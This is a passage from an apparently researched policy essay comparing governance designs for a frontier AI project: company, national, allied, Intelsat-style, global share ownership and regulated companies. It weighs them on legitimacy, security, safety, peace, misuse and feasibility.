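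Intelsat's founders partly avoided the demand for everyone's agreement at the start. The United States negotiated first with a small group, partly for speed, but the interim terms required everyone to renegotiate within a few years. The permanent agreement of 1973 reduced the United States' control, including its share of the votes. An AI project could make a similar promise to states outside its founding group. But the promise would suffer from the commitment problem, because advanced AI, unlike satellites, might make the United States strong enough to ignore other states by the time the talks began. The excluded states would therefore want some rights that took effect immediately.

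## Does a company, a state or an alliance meet the criteria best?

An alliance gives several parliaments a way to consent to a frontier AI project, but consent is only part of one criterion. Belfield compared three kinds of Western project on all seven criteria and ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst): those run by a large technology company, by a national government, and by a US-led alliance of governments and companies.

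| Criterion | Private | National | Allied | Belfield's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 | One company or country would be deciding for humanity, and a company offers little guarantee of sharing the benefits |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 | States can impose stricter security than companies, but partners add routes for spies |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | Companies hurry to market and do not bear all the costs of an accident; an alliance would put the largest training runs in one place, under several decision-makers |
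| Non-adversarial | 2 | 3 | 1 | Companies race for customers, but a national project may make other states race; an alliance would have a clearer lead |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 | Other states may fear that a national project's AI will be used against them; an alliance can better signal peaceful intent |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 | Companies have weak controls, but a national project concentrates power that could undermine democracy |
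| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 | Company projects already exist, while an alliance needs the most agreement |

Belfield meant the ranking to contribute to a debate, not to settle it.

### How much the ranking can show

The alliance has the best total when the ranks are added up, with 10 against 16 each for the company and the state. This doesn't make it a clear winner, because ranks show only the order. The alliance would rank one place below the national project on security whether it was slightly or far less secure. Adding the ranks also assumes that all seven criteria matter equally.

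The alliance's first-place rankings depend largely on two claims, that several governments would share the decisions and that the alliance would have a clear lead. Belfield himself expects the United States to make the final decisions, which weakens the first claim. A clear lead may also provoke rivals as well as relieve pressure. If both claims fail, the alliance could lose most of its first-place rankings.

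The result also changes if a government treats one criterion as a requirement. Suppose it will accept only a project that can protect its model weights from a determined foreign state, and judges that only a national project could. It would then choose the national project, even though that project's total is tied for worst.

Suppose the government needs a project that can start soon and rules out the alliance as infeasible. The national project does better than the company on legitimacy, security and safety, but worse on racing, peace and misuse. Feasibility can't break the tie, because the government has already used it to choose the candidates. The government has to decide which three criteria matter more, because the table doesn't rank them.

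### Two models for an alliance

People often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI". European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when accelerators were becoming too expensive for small countries to build alone. Belfield sees the same cost pressure in AI. But CERN does open science and has included scientists from rival states, while a frontier model has military uses and is worth stealing. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

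Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme. Lockheed Martin leads the work, companies in partner countries act as subcontractors, and the partners share the cost. The programme shows that allies will pay for a technology that the United States controls. He acknowledges that it is also notorious for delays and overspending.

A partner can also contribute to a joint project and then be shut out of it. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, which Turkey had invested in and made parts for, because Turkey had bought Russian air defence missiles. Britain gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied it access to the bomb after the war. An ally whose ministries and hospitals relied on a joint AI project could suffer sooner, since the operator can cut off access to a model in minutes.

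### Giving allies votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would give allies more control than Belfield's plan would. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip-making. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build its models.

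The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that follow the rules without joining would share 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would not get votes.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four allies could therefore block a release. The requirement for founders' agreement is the allies' main protection, because their combined 15% of the votes would be too small to block a decision on its own.

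Half the computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures should make it harder for the United States to seize the project once it succeeds.

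The original Intelsat is a partial precedent. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of the vote, but important decisions also needed at least 8.5% to 12.5% from other members. The permanent agreement later capped the US share at 40%.

It is hard to see why the leading country would accept such limits on AI. Forethought argues that the United States would get a monopoly it largely controlled, along with allied money, scientists and chip-making equipment. Allies could also threaten to withhold that equipment or start their own project. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

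The draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10^27 operations. According to Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of that, so companies could have kept training frontier models outside the supposed monopoly. Members could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more data centres.

### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more existing companies sell shares worldwide, including to citizens and investment funds of rival states. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign owners would then have less reason to race or sabotage the project, and powerful investors at home would have a reason to oppose a government takeover.

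Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a US government project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

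This comparison is more convincing for profits than for influence. Under either arrangement, the US government could still decide which models the project may release. Anthropic's IPO shows that a company can sell shares without giving up control, although Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely.

Shares would also do little to reassure a rival's generals. A Chinese pension fund with a stake in an American company couldn't stop the US defence department from using its models. Bostrom accepts that rivals might build their own AI even if they had invested heavily, but says they would have stronger reasons to do so if the leading project were closed to them. He is probably right about the commercial reasons, but the military ones would remain.

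### A US government project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised US frontier AI project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. As well as the board of experts, she proposes letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Increasingly senior people would have to approve continuing the pause.

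A supermajority of the board would have to approve proceeding before training, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model, and before the model received wider permissions. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people who wanted to proceed would not also be judging them. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises, and another team would develop ways to verify international agreements.

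A single project could follow such rules more easily than a company could, since no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring them. But the rules deal mainly with accidents, and Hastings-Woodhouse's study doesn't cover the concentration of power. Belfield ranks a national project last because of that risk.

Her proposed board would limit it somewhat. One model is the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The Senate must confirm its five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Such a board would restrain a president who respected the law, but it would help less against one whose allies controlled Congress.

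### One project or several?

A government could also regulate several companies and leave them separate. The table compares this option with the three other designs.

| Criterion | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment | Centralised US project | Several regulated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allies vote, and some outsiders share profits | Investors worldwide share profits, but the poor own little | Congress can consent, but foreigners cannot | The host's legislature sets the rules |
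| Secure | Strong protection, but many countries involved | Depends on the company and help from its host | State vetting and isolation | Several targets, each needing state help |
| Safe | Two-thirds must agree to deployment | The host can block a release | The board approves each stage | The regulator can block a release, if the law allows |
| Non-adversarial | Ends the race among members | Rivals share the leader's profits | Ends the domestic race, but may spur China | The race continues within limits |
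| Peaceful | China may join and share benefits | Rivals may invest, but military fears remain | Likely to alarm rivals most | Depends on how the armed forces use the models |
| Not prone to misuse | Four founders can block major decisions | Company and government can restrain each other | Relies on Congress and the courts | No single company controls every leading model |
| Feasible | Needs a treaty and American concessions | Close to what exists | Needs contested legal powers | The companies exist, but the regulation is incomplete |

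In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) found it very unclear whether one project or several would be better, but tentatively preferred several because a single project would concentrate power.

The best argument for merging the American companies is that it would end the domestic race. Suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. It can pause for only three months before it loses its lead, but a merged American project could pause for nine.

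But a rule that made every American company pause would also allow nine months, without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson point out that regulation can reduce racing, that teams within one project may still compete, and that competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems. The regulator would have to check several companies instead of one, and each would have a motive to cheat. Neither approach would end the race with China, which might respond to a merger by speeding up.

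A merger would also remove some protection against abuse of power. With several companies, one company's models can check another's for secret loyalties, and a government can change suppliers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough. If that happened, control of a single project would bring more political power than any other position in the world.

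A government should compare a merger with good regulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the domestic race adds six percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that regulation would remove four of them while a merger would remove all six. The merger would then reduce the risk by only two points more than regulation, and a government should reject it if it raises the chance of a comparably bad power grab by more than two points. If regulation would remove only one point, the merger's advantage grows to five points and the case for it is much stronger. Doubts about regulators are therefore the best reason to consider a merger.

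Belfield's plan contains a possible compromise. The central project would train a model and transfer it to licensed companies or agencies in each partner country, and they would adapt it and sell access. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium for many power stations. The central project would have less control over how people used its models, but more copies would mean more chances for theft. The licensed companies would also need close supervision, because later training now adds so much to a model's abilities.

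### Could governments afford an alliance, and would they join?

Belfield expected that a cluster for the largest training runs of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a company building one would be "betting the company". Companies have been more willing to spend than he expected. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to about $740 billion that year. The US government therefore needs allied money less than he supposed. Most allies could not match such spending alone, so they have more reason to want to join an American project.

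Chips give the allies better leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials or manufacturing that American chip designers need. If allies withheld these, a US-only project would slow down. But Belfield concedes that the threat is doubtful, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence against China. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan, home of the most important chip manufacturer, out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Any new project would also have to order chips a generation ahead, since other customers would already have claimed the current ones.

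Belfield assumed that allies would strongly prefer a US-led project and that a project of their own would be their second choice. Some of them began their own on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The initiative will combine public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will have initial funding of more than €1 billion, is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers.

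The laboratory will be small by frontier standards. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Belfield earlier cited reports that the Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary published without human review, says that the laboratory would have 100 million chip-hours a year. If that is right, the laboratory could run about 11,400 chips continuously and, at the rate assumed earlier, perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year. That would be enough to train a large model, but would leave little for the experiments that come before training. Governments have already launched this joint project, but it is not yet a frontier AI project and does not include the United States.

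Other European plans also fall short of a joint project. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) describes shared infrastructure that different developers could use. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. These governments were asking for a way to check other people's projects, which they could have without owning a project themselves.

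American policy has also made an alliance less plausible. The June order barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models applied even to citizens of allied countries. An allied project would need the same government to give allied scientists dependable access. Allies might still accept an American invitation, but they would probably want stronger guarantees than the consultation Belfield expects them to get.

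### Would the law and the companies allow it?

The US government's main legal tool would probably be the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to fill its orders first. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the act might let the president force companies to accept contracts and take control of so much computing power that private companies could no longer train frontier models. Whether this would work in practice is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Two courts disagreed in 2026 about the much narrower powers that the defence department used against Anthropic, so trying to take over the whole industry would almost certainly lead to years of litigation.

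Belfield therefore wants the companies as willing partners that can profit from the project. Buying them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars. Seizing them would face strong legal and political opposition and could damage the stock market, since technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500's value.

But a later phase of his plan would give the allied project priority in buying the most advanced chips, and perhaps eventually make it the only buyer. A company that joined because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips would not have given much consent. Bostrom expects the leading companies to prefer running their own projects to doing contract work for an international one. The proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 suggest the same preference, since the companies accept testing and limits but would each stay in business.

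Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project to train one frontier model to a high standard of safety and security. The partners would invest more only if it went well. The pilot would test whether governments could work together before any company had to merge, though even the pilot would need a very large cluster.

Whether a government should attempt an alliance depends on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose a successful alliance is worth 100 and well-regulated companies are worth 60. If the government neglects regulation while it pursues an alliance and the alliance fails, the outcome is worth 40. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least one in three.

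If the government builds up regulation while attempting an allied project, a failed attempt might still leave it with something worth 55, and the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is only about 11%. Much of the work would help with both, because an allied project would need the same auditors, chip records and security inspections as regulated companies do.
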